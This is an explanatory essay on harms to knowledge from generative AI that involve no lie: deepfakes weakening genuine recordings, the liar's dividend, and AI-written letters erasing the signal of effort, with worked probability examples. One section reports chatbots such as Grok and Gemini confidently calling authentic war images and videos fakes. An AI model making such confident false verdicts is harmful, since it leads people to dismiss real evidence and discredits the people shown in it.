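# Harms to Knowledge from Generative AI That Involve No Overt Deception

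## What counts as an epistemic harm, and how it differs from deception

Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of a person or group to form true, well-founded beliefs, or to the sources and practices they rely on to do so. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can cause this harm through deception, as when a fraudster clones a voice and somebody believes it is real. It can also cause harm when nobody lies and every output is accurate. Harms of this second kind are less familiar and harder to define.

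On a video call, a finance employee sees and hears what seems to be her finance director telling her to make an urgent payment. The face and voice are a deepfake, which is synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered with AI) that realistically depicts a person or event. The money goes to a thief. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) lists voice and video impersonation in high-stakes transactions among the ways generative AI strengthens ordinary fraud.

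A hiring manager might receive two hundred truthful application letters, from applicants who hold the degrees and did the jobs they describe. But if most of them had a chatbot write the letter, nearly all the letters would be fluent and tailored to the job, and she could no longer tell from the writing who took care over it.

Nobody has deceived the hiring manager, and if she knows what chatbots can do, she need not believe anything false about any applicant. But she has lost information, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of all applicants are conscientious and that, before chatbots, 60% of the conscientious ones and 20% of the rest sent a letter tailored to the post. Conscientious applicants were then three times as likely as the others to send one (a likelihood ratio of 3), so the sender of a tailored letter was conscientious with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Once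 95% of both groups send tailored letters, the ratio is 1 and the probability drops to 50%, which is what she would have guessed without reading the letter. Her estimate is correct, but it doesn't help her choose between applicants. How far real letters have moved towards a ratio of 1 is an empirical question.

### The terms

Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, say that an epistemic harm makes someone worse off as a knower. They take care to separate harming a person from wronging them, which means breaching a duty owed to them. If a better and cheaper restaurant opens and its competitor has to close, the competitor's owner has suffered a harm but no wrong. The hiring manager seems to be in much the same position, since it is doubtful that applicants owe her unaided prose. (Within their own subject, epistemic injustice, where the standard case is a listener whose prejudice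 leads him to disbelieve a speaker, Dunne and Kotsonis hold that harm always follows from a wrong. Harms from chatbots need not have that structure.)

Deception is a narrower notion than epistemic harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. A householder can deceive a thief without saying anything, by packing a bag in plain view so that the thief will think the house is empty. Overt deception is narrower still, and means using a false or faked item to make someone believe something untrue, as in the deepfake call.

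Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motives of the people who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to mislead. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. Some authors use "hallucination" much more broadly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) applies it to flattery, oversimplification and a false appearance of consensus, as well as to invented citations. These faults are real, but a term that covers both an invented newspaper report and an oversimplified summary doesn't help distinguish them, and the two need different remedies.

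Philosophers disagree about whether leaving someone ignorant can be deception. On Chisholm and Feehan's account, a man who hides part of the newspaper so that his wife will not learn of an earthquake deceives her "negatively", by preventing a true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this view because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from mistakenly thinking it is Riga. The entry's view looks right for the hiring manager, who is ignorant but not mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan, who also thought that people can deceive inadvertently, might reply that the applicants deceived her without meaning to. That would stretch "deception" to cover anyone whose honest conduct happens to leave someone else less well informed.

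Judith Simon, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, also prefers a wide definition, one that does not require intent. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, she argues that a false belief does the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, that outsiders often cannot establish intent, and that a wide definition makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares discrimination law, which has a doctrine based on a practice's effect rather than its motive. She also grants that her definition blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. There are good reasons to use her definition for assigning blame, but it does not cover the hiring manager's case, because deception in Simon's sense still leaves the victim with a false belief.

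### What overt deception has and the other harms may lack

The deepfake call has a false item (the video), someone responsible for it (the thief), a person who comes to believe it (the employee) and a moment when this happens (the call). An investigator can easily record all four. The table shows which of these features are present in five cases where generative AI may leave people knowing less.

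| Case | A false item? | Someone responsible? | A person who believes it? | A moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician calls a genuine recording fake, and viewers no longer know what to think | Not the recording, only the denial | The politician, for the denial; nobody for the general doubt | Some do; others are merely unsure | Yes for the denial, no for the doubt |
| Truthful application letters all read equally well | No | No single applicant | No | No |
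| A chatbot's summary of a dispute contains only true sentences but leaves out one side | No false sentence | Unclear | Yes, of a lopsided picture | Yes, though the reader rarely notices it |
| A student takes correct answers from a chatbot and gradually stops checking | No | Partly the student, partly the provider | No, her beliefs are true | No |
| Many people put their questions to a few similar models, and their ideas and sources grow alike | No | No | No | No |

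The politician's case is closest to ordinary deception because it contains a lie, but the lie exploits an existing doubt. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. People call this advantage the liar's dividend. *The Generative AI Paradox* describes two ways a society can fail when fakes are common and checking takes substantial resources: credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, where they believe nothing, including true evidence. Cynics are hard to fool with a deepfake, but their distrust also makes it hard for them to find out what happened.

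By the bottom of the table, none of the features remain. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) names the last two cases as risks, calling them cognitive atrophy and epistemic homogenisation. Homogenisation could occur if most people come to rely on AI agents that behave alike because they have overlapping training data and similar objectives. These are forecasts rather than findings, but if they are right, the harm consists of many small effects on many people, none large enough to stand out as an event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about the erosion of knowledge generally, describing a scenario that is not catastrophic for any individual and becomes serious only across millions of people and thousands of decisions.

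### Between lying and telling the truth

Philosophers and lawyers had names for some of these harms long before chatbots. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) break a full-blown lie into an intent to deceive, a literally false statement, and a wrong impression in the listener, then ask what remains when one of these is missing.

A speaker can deceive without saying anything false, by paltering. One of the two men makes furniture as a hobby. When a visitor admires the shop-bought desk in his office, he can say "thank you" and leave the visitor believing that he built it. The other plays tournament bridge and can mention that he reached the finals of a world pairs championship, without adding that a tenth of all pairs do. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define the practice as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, and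 distinguish it from lying by omission, where the speaker passively leaves something out. The lopsided chatbot summary in the table has a similar effect on the reader, but it is a palter only if somebody intended the slant, such as a company that tunes its model to favour its own products.

When the wrong impression is missing, the listener has seen through the attempt. Schauer and Zeckhauser mention inflated letters of recommendation, which experienced readers mentally mark down. They set such cases aside because nobody ends up mistaken, which is reasonable when the subject is deception. But marking down only works while some letters are more inflated than others. If all of them are inflated to the same level of praise, even a reader who corrects for it perfectly can't tell the candidates apart, which is the same problem the hiring manager had.

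The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for talk whose speaker does not care whether it is true. An example is a student who has not done the reading but tries to sound as if he had. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false, and that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing by passing himself off as someone trying to get things right.

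The post takes its title from a 2024 paper in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind because they are indifferent to truth whether or not they have intentions. If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, it is designed to aim at convincing, human-sounding text, not accuracy. They argue more tentatively that chatbots also produce hard bullshit, and say this depends on contested views about minds and meaning.

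Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, accept this as a description of a model that nobody has constrained. But they reply that developers tune real products partly to make answers true, so those products are not wholly indifferent to truth. That seems a good reply. The bullshit label is also limited because it describes where a statement comes from, not what it does to anyone. Indifferent talk can be mostly true, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow, and a listener who knows to check it may lose very little.

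Wachter and colleagues prefer the term "careless speech" for text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as authoritative, and that has at least one of seven defects. Three of the defects involve something false: a wrong or invented fact, a reference with no basis in the text it cites, and an inaccurate summary of a source. The other four can occur without any false sentence. An answer can rest on a single school of thought (only Western theories for a question about philosophy, say), leave out context that the reader needs, give no sign of how uncertain it is, or cite no sources. They call the immediate harm to the reader "being misinformed". They also describe a collective and cumulative harm, the erosion of shared knowledge and of the habits by which people test claims.

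The concept fits this subject better than bullshit or paltering because it requires neither a bad motive nor a falsehood. The definition is stronger than the evidence for the cumulative harm. Wachter and colleagues base their argument on how language models work and on psychological experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive. They do not measure any decline in what people know, and they say the collective harm could not yet be fully accounted for. The two outputs they show, both from 2023, give a wrong birthplace and report an indictment of Boris Johnson that never happened. These are ordinary factual errors, but their thesis is that subtler faults matter more.

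### Is the category too wide, and does it rest on hidden falsehoods?

A sceptic can fairly object that "damage to the ability to form well-founded beliefs" would fit almost any social change. Printing, pocket calculators, search engines and the closure of local newspapers have all changed how people find things out.

The answer depends on what counts as "damage". Dunne and Kotsonis insist that there is no harm unless someone is demonstrably worse off, which requires an alternative to compare against. The sensible comparison is between how well people can answer a question now, using whatever has replaced the old evidence, and how well the same people could answer it without the change. Suppose the hiring manager drops letters and sets a short work test that 80% of conscientious applicants and 20% of the others pass. A pass now means an 80% chance that the applicant is conscientious, whereas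 a tailored letter used to mean a 75% chance. She is better informed than before even though letters have become worthless, and her only loss is the effort of running the test. The old letters were also imperfect evidence, since 40% of conscientious applicants sent a generic one, some of them perhaps because they were writing in a second language.

Comparisons with the past can draw on existing data, but they can mislead. Wachter and colleagues note that misinformation and distrust of science were already growing in Western societies when language models arrived, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute some of that earlier trend to AI. A short comparison can also miss harms that take time to appear. Dunne and Kotsonis give the example of drinking water from lead pipes. Similarly, a student who stops checking answers might seem fine for a year. The result can also differ between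 individuals and groups. Each chatbot user may get better answers than she would have found alone, while the group loses the variety of sources that used to expose shared mistakes.

That test excludes a good deal from the category. Someone who used to look facts up in an encyclopaedia and now learns them equally well from a chatbot has lost nothing. But writers often skip the comparison. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns of "epistemic learned helplessness", a state in which people give up on finding the truth because telling it from falsehood has become too hard. This is a plausible hypothesis, but to count it as a harm already under way, someone would have to show that people give up more often than they otherwise would and know less as a result.

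The other objection is that these harms can always be traced back to a falsehood. Nobody would doubt genuine recordings if there were no fakes. Someone who sends a polished AI-written letter implies that they wrote it with care, which is untrue. And a student's failure to check a chatbot's answers matters only because chatbots are sometimes wrong.

The objection is largely correct about recordings, though a viewer who doubts a genuine video may never have seen a fake one. It fails for letters, because even if every applicant added a line saying that a chatbot wrote the letter, which would remove the implied false claim, the manager still could not tell the careful applicants from the rest. Homogenisation does not require a falsehood either, since a thousand answers can all be accurate and still draw on the same few sources.

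The student is the hard case. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) locates the core harm in "the structural bypassing of evaluation" rather than in false output: the answer arrives finished, with no visible trace of doubt or conflicting evidence, and the user has nothing to do but accept it. On this view the danger grows as the systems improve. Li and colleagues make a related claim, which they call the "accuracy paradox", that a more accurate system can lead people to trust it blindly and so weaken the checks that would have caught its remaining errors. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and they are more compatible with the objection than they may seem. If a system were always right and always available, a person who never checked it would end up with true beliefs. She would lack reasons of her own for them, which matters if one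 cares whether beliefs are well founded as well as true. The practical loss would come later, when the system erred or she had to manage without it. So the objection is half right in this case. The harm does not begin with a falsehood, but much of the damage depends on one eventually occurring.

### Why deepfakes and invented facts get more attention

Schauer and Zeckhauser observed that lies are easier to identify than palters, and therefore easier to punish, while a palterer who gets caught can say that his listener misunderstood. They conjectured that palters do more harm in total than lies for this reason, though they admitted that a tally would be difficult. If a harm has no author, there is no one to question. Will Fleisher and Dunja Šešelja note in a 2023 abstract on PhilArchive that philosophers have said little about who must prevent epistemic harms that only an unorganised group,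 acting together, could prevent.

Regulators also tend to look for errors. Li and colleagues reviewed guidance from data protection authorities in Britain, Belgium, Sweden and the EU and found that it centred on accuracy. Clear errors are easier to complain about. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and it produced a false story that he had murdered his children, he could identify the false text and the company responsible for it. European law is also better suited to such clear cases. Wachter and colleagues surveyed its rules on harmful speech, including those on defamation, privacy, discrimination and public safety, and found that subtly incorrect or misleading answers from a language model did not fit cleanly into any of them.

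## How realistic fakes weaken genuine recordings

A video is good evidence of an event if it would have been hard to produce had the event not happened. A clip of a minister pocketing an envelope of cash used to be persuasive because faking it required actors, a set and some luck. Generative AI has made such scenes easy to fake, which weakens genuine clips too, since a viewer who can't tell a good fake from a real recording has to give both the same weight.

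In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. He relies on Brian Skyrms's account of signals, on which a signal carries information to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of what it indicates. Smoke, for example, is informative about fire because there is seldom smoke without fire. On this account, deepfakes can make videos less informative even if no viewer ever falls for a fake.

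### A worked example

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If he did, there is a 50% chance that a supporting video will surface. If he didn't, the chance is only 0.5%, because few people would bother to stage one. The video is therefore 100 times as likely if the claim is true, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes's rule, the viewer should multiply the odds before seeing the video by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 100 to 9, so the viewer should now be about 92% sure (100/109) that the minister took the bribe.

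Now suppose that cheap fakes raise the 0.5% to 10%. The ratio drops to 5, the odds become 5 to 9, and the viewer should be only about 36% sure (5/14) after seeing the same clip. In both cases, the video is genuine and the viewer reasons correctly.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such accusations, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a video. Of the 900 false ones, four or five used to come with a video, and now 90 do. So 90 of the 140 videos now show something that never happened, and a viewer with no other evidence can't know that a genuine one is real.

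| Chance of a video if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing a video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 85% |
| 10% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the video has no value as evidence, like the hiring manager's tailored letters. Skyrms measures information as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises. By this measure, the video carries 3.2 bits of information about the bribe in the first row and 1.8 in the third.

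These percentages are invented, and real ones would differ from subject to subject. The effect depends on how often convincing fakes turn up for a particular kind of claim, not on how many fakes exist overall. A few dozen faked bribery clips could make a genuine clip of a minister taking a bribe much weaker evidence, while millions of AI-generated cat videos would have no effect on it. Recordings of politicians and wars are probably the most exposed, because so many people have a motive to fake them.

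A viewer can also suffer this loss while believing the truth. Keith Raymond Harris argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can interfere with knowledge without interfering with true belief, because they undermine the belief's warrant, which is roughly what separates knowing from being right by luck. Someone who sees the genuine clip and remains 92% sure, because she has never heard of deepfakes, is right about the minister, but she would have been just as sure if the clip were fake.

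### Recordings as a check on what people say

Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, is more concerned with people who describe events than with people who watch them on video. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, and she argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" that keeps people honest about what they report.

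Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied harassing a reporter who had recorded him. He said he could not identify the voice because "I can only hear my voice through my own body". The public did not believe him, and he resigned.

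Rini thinks recordings matter even more for the lies they prevent. A witness who knows that somebody's phone may have captured the event has a reason to be careful, even if he is dishonest. Suppose an official would lose ten times as much from being exposed as he would gain from lying, so that lying benefits him on average only if the risk of exposure is below 10%. If there is a 20% chance that a recording will surface, and audiences accept recordings 90% of the time, the risk is 18% and he tells the truth. If they accept recordings only 40% of the time, the risk is 8% and he lies, even if nobody has made a fake of him.

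Rini predicted a series of "backstop crises", public arguments in which a politician says that a damning recording is a deepfake and experts disagree over the lip movements. She argued that after enough of them, people would stop treating recordings as something close to seeing for themselves and would treat them more like paintings, which are only as reliable as whoever made them. To illustrate the difference, she describes seeing a painting in Berlin of the temple at Agrigento, which she had visited. The painting looked wrong to her, so she looked up a photograph, which showed that the painter had rearranged the view to suit his composition.

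But people have long faked photographs. Stalin's censors removed his former colleagues from pictures, and Photoshop put similar tools on home computers decades ago, apparently without destroying people's willingness to believe witnesses. Rini replies that video with sound feels more real than still photographs, so losing confidence in it would do more harm. She also points out that a doubter could once ask for a second recording, but AI can now fake the second as easily as the first.

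The arithmetic supports her last point. Three independent videos, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, have a combined ratio of 125 and would bring the viewer's confidence back to about 93%. Three videos from the same forger provide little more evidence than one. Corroboration still works when the recordings come from people who had no contact with each other, which is one reason investigators want footage from several phones.

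*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, argues that deepfakes have precedents in the history of photographic manipulation, and that they are much less alarming once one recognises how far trust in recordings depends on social norms. If people believe news footage partly because broadcasters have a duty not to doctor it and would face consequences for doing so, they still have that reason to believe it when a new way of doctoring footage appears. This seems right for footage with a known source, but it is less reassuring about anonymous phone clips, and the recordings that expose wrongdoing by officials are often of that kind.

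Rini described her forecast as speculative. She suspected that false testimony had declined since recording became widespread, but she did not measure the decline. She also wrote that within a few years there might be little reason to trust the word of strangers. The backstop crises she predicted have occurred, as the wartime cases below illustrate. But a handful of disputed videos is not evidence of a general collapse of testimony, which would be a far larger change.

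### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named the liar's dividend, predicted in 2019 that some people would try to escape accountability by calling authentic recordings deepfakes.

Doubt about a genuine recording can do harm even when the doubters are sincere. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some of his opponents said the video was a deepfake and thought he might be dead. Rini notes that it now seems unlikely to have been a deepfake, and that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

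*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments, run on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, to test whether the tactic works. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a video and others read text. In the experiments that compared the two, the text was a transcript of the video. Some participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician, while a comparison group saw none. In one version he said, in effect, that nobody can know what is true these days. In another he blamed his opponents and urged his supporters to rally behind him.

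The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, in the two experiments that used both formats.

| Scandal reported by | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

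An effect of 0.2 is medium-sized by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, it meant the share of readers who would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician. In another experiment, the "nobody can know" claim won the politician more support than an apology did.

Dismissing a real video as a deepfake helped politicians in only one of four tests, the one with the rallying message just after the 2022 midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that it worked there because the election had strengthened partisan feeling, or because more people had by then heard of deepfakes. The share who had not heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. They also note that the comparison between text and video is flawed, because a politician facing a written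 report only had to say that it was untrue, while one facing a video had to allege that somebody had made a fake.

The experiments did find a liar's dividend, but mainly where AI was least involved. Calling the story misinformation did not produce significantly more support than a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may benefit no more today than they always did, though they add that plain denials may also work better now. False claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

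The effect on belief is less clear. Early versions of the belief question showed no consistent change. In the last experiment, participants were asked whether the politician had really said the words. Of those who saw no response from him, 44% thought he had, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw him claim it was misinformation. That is a large drop for such weak evidence. Guilty and innocent politicians both have strong reasons to deny a scandal, so a denial has a likelihood ratio not far from 1 and should barely change a careful reader's belief.

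In a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in Britain, Vaccari and Chadwick studied the effect of seeing a fake, using a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. One group saw the full video, which reveals the trick, and others saw only excerpts that hid it. The researchers then asked whether Obama had really said the words, and included a "don't know" option to distinguish people who were fooled from people who were unsure. The deepfake was more likely to leave people unsure than to fool them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

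Both sets of experiments are now dated. The fake of Obama needed a skilled mimic for the voice, and the last American survey took place in the month ChatGPT was released. Participants in 2021 had good reason to think that a damaging video was hard to fake, which puts them in the top row of the first table. If people have since moved down the table, video should now give less protection against false denials. This is a prediction from the theory, and the old results can't confirm it.

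### When the doubt falls on genuine images

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 produced several disputes over authentic images. On 28 February, American strikes hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said around 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Later checks showed that it was authentic, Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot report in an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They point out that the Iranian state has itself long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

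Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok chatbots reportedly added to the confusion by saying the same photograph showed a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, lists the case as *Incident 1493*. Researchers used satellite images and other visual evidence to confirm that the photograph was taken in Minab.

*Incident 1495* in the AI Incident Database concerns a video that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, posted on 15 March to counter rumours, aired by Iranian state media, that he was dead or injured. The video showed him getting coffee. Grok reportedly labelled it AI-generated or a deepfake in replies to users, but Reuters verified where and when it was filmed. When Netanyahu posted another video, with the American ambassador, Grok labelled it "satirical AI-generated content", NDTV reported. Even the OECD's automated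 monitor of AI incidents filed the café clip as a suspected deepfake, in *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (OECD, 2026), because it had picked up an article in which a content creator pointed to supposed visual anomalies.

In the Minab case, Gemini and Grok mistook a new photograph for an old one. People have made this mistake about news pictures for years, and it has nothing to do with deepfakes. Both incidents also involve false statements, so they are not pure examples of harm without falsehood. They belong here because the statements made authentic evidence look worthless to people who were trying to check it.

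Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a starving child, taken in Gaza in July 2025, as one from Yemen in 2016. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* recounts that internet users then accused the French newspaper Libération, which had printed the picture, of manipulation.

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of accepting fakes. The British fact-checker Full Fact found that Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as a real photograph related to the burial. A checker that errs in both directions is of little use. If a chatbot accepted 60% of genuine videos and 50% of fakes (invented figures again), its approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and would raise the viewer's confidence in the bribery clip from 36% to just 40%. Users may still treat its verdict as expert opinion.

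Ordinary people face the same suspicion without a news agency to vouch for them. *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* (Novak, 2025) describes Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky noticed garbled words such as "pealistic" woven into a blanket in his photograph and concluded that scammers had generated him with AI. Ismail is real, though the suspicion had some basis, since garbled lettering was a common flaw in AI images and donation scams exist. People kept calling him fake even as he continued to post proof.

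### Where people go when they doubt what they see

If people respond to fakes by relying more on sources that check their material, the damage will be smaller than the first table suggests. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in a field experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and respected German newspaper.

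In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short quiz. Half looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to say which had been made with AI. The other half saw similar pictures and tried to name the countries where they were taken. Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely more than they would have got by guessing among the four options, while those who took the geography quiz got 88%.

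The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in news outlets and social media platforms, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, but only by about 0.05 standard deviations (in 2025 Campante and colleagues had put the fall at 0.1). Yet their daily visits to the newspaper rose by about 2.5% over the next three days relative to the other group. Five months later they were about one percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which meant a third fewer cancellations.

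Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate reports, and AI fakes add noise to every outlet's reports. A careful outlet can filter out some of the noise. Its reports still become less reliable, so trust in it falls, but its rivals' reports get worse faster, so its advantage over them grows. Rini's comparison with paintings leads to a similar conclusion. If a picture is only as reliable as whoever vouches for it, people will need someone to confirm that it is genuine.

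This is good evidence against the idea that doubt must end in cynicism, but it comes from an unusual group. About 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed to a quality newspaper, and only the heavy readers among them visited more. People who get their news from strangers' posts may have no trusted outlet to turn to, and this experiment can't show what they would do. The effect on attitudes may not last, since a follow-up survey with a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust.

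In a 2023 article for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, misinformation was already plentiful and its influence is limited by how few people want it, so producing more should change little. Better quality should not change much either, because crude fakes and mislabelled photographs already work on people inclined to believe them. The philosopher Tom Sorell similarly argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) that how believable a fake is does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of whether lessons about generative AI help people tell true news from false, cites research showing that internet users encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed, although public concern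 about it is high.

This is a fairly persuasive argument about deception, at least for the technology of 2023, but it doesn't resolve the problem of doubt and in one way makes it worse. If fakes are rarer than people think, people who have believed the warnings are rejecting genuine recordings for no good reason.

### When distrust is a mistake

A viewer who has heard that fakes are everywhere might assume a 10% chance that a false accusation will come with a video. If the real figure is 1%, she will be only 36% sure the accusation is true when she should be 85% sure. The German quiz could easily cause this error. Readers learned from it, correctly, that they can't tell AI pictures from photographs, but they didn't learn how often the pictures they see in the news are AI-generated. They need both facts to judge a picture.

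Too little distrust is just as harmful. If the real figure is 10% and the viewer still trusts videos as she did before deepfakes, she will be 92% sure of every accusation that comes with a clip, even though nearly two-thirds of those accusations will be false. More doubt would improve her judgment. Researchers therefore can't call a drop in trust in a survey a harm until they know how trustworthy the material was.

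Distrust is also a mistake when it depends on whom the recording embarrasses. Rini expected people to split along party lines over a contested tape, with each side believing its own politicians' denials. If someone demands forensic proof against her own party but accepts a blurry clip against the other, her distrust is not a response to how common fakes are, even if she cites deepfakes as the reason.

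Even a viewer who adjusts correctly for fakes is worse off than she was before them. She is right to be only 36% sure, but she could once be 92% sure. How much of this loss is permanent depends on what else she can consult. Suppose a competent investigator, checking the video against satellite images and other footage, would pass 90% of genuine videos and 10% of fakes. A video that passed would have a likelihood ratio of 45, and the viewer could be about 83% sure. She would recover most of what she lost, but she would have to wait, and someone would have to do the checking.

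Reuters verified the recording of Netanyahu within days, and researchers verified those of the graves at Minab. Most recordings never get such attention, so the people in them have to prove that the recordings are genuine, as Saeed Ismail and the bereaved families of Minab found.

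## How cheap text weakens writing as a sign of effort or competence

When nearly every application letter is fluent and tailored, the hiring manager loses what economists call a signal, something people can observe and use to infer what they can't, such as competence. In the standard theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, a signal is informative only if less able people must spend more time, effort or money to produce it than more able people do. It isn't enough that everyone must spend a lot.

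Suppose a tailored letter is worth $10 to an applicant because it adds ten percentage points to her chance of getting a $100 job. A strong applicant can write one in 15 minutes, a weak one needs an hour, and both value their time at $20 an hour. The letter costs the strong applicant $5 and the weak one $20, so only the strong one writes it. If the employer instead charged every applicant a $5 fee, both would pay it, and the employer would not learn which one was stronger. A chatbot that writes anyone's letter for ten cents has the same effect, because both applicants will then send a letter.

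In practice, some weak applicants write tailored letters and some strong ones don't. Suppose half of 200 applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones write a tailored letter. The employer gets 80 letters from strong applicants and 20 from weak ones, so a letter raises the chance that its sender is strong from 50% to 80%. If AI raises those rates to 95% and 90%, the employer gets 95 letters from strong applicants and 90 from weak ones. A letter then raises the chance only to about 51%, because the likelihood ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.06. The employer also has 185 letters to read instead of 100.

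AI doesn't have to weaken a signal, however. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model what happens when AI makes impressive applications and business pitches easier to produce. Empiricrafting's podcast interview with Cowgill, also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, sums up the answer as "it depends", because AI can either hide differences between people or reveal skill more clearly. If AI raised the share of good pitches from 30% to 80% among strong founders and only from 10% to 20% among weak ones, a good pitch would become slightly better evidence of a strong founder. Finding out which effect occurs in a given kind of writing requires data.

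### Cover letters on a freelance platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable (Galdin, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

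The company gave the researchers its internal data. They selected about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications. The researchers split the sample at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool, which lets some paying members generate a proposal with one click.

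Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, including whether the writer had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost word for word from another earned no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only a minute and a half, so AI could easily match that effort.

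The table shows the observed results. The later figures for proposals come from March to July 2024, and a "better" proposal is one that scores one standard deviation higher.

| Observed result | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Do better proposals predict five-star work? | Yes | No |

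Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore had good reason to pay for tailoring. Proposals later written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer to write tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer detect effort from the proposal.

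The proposals' scores varied more than before, so an employer could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. But she could infer very little about the worker from the difference.

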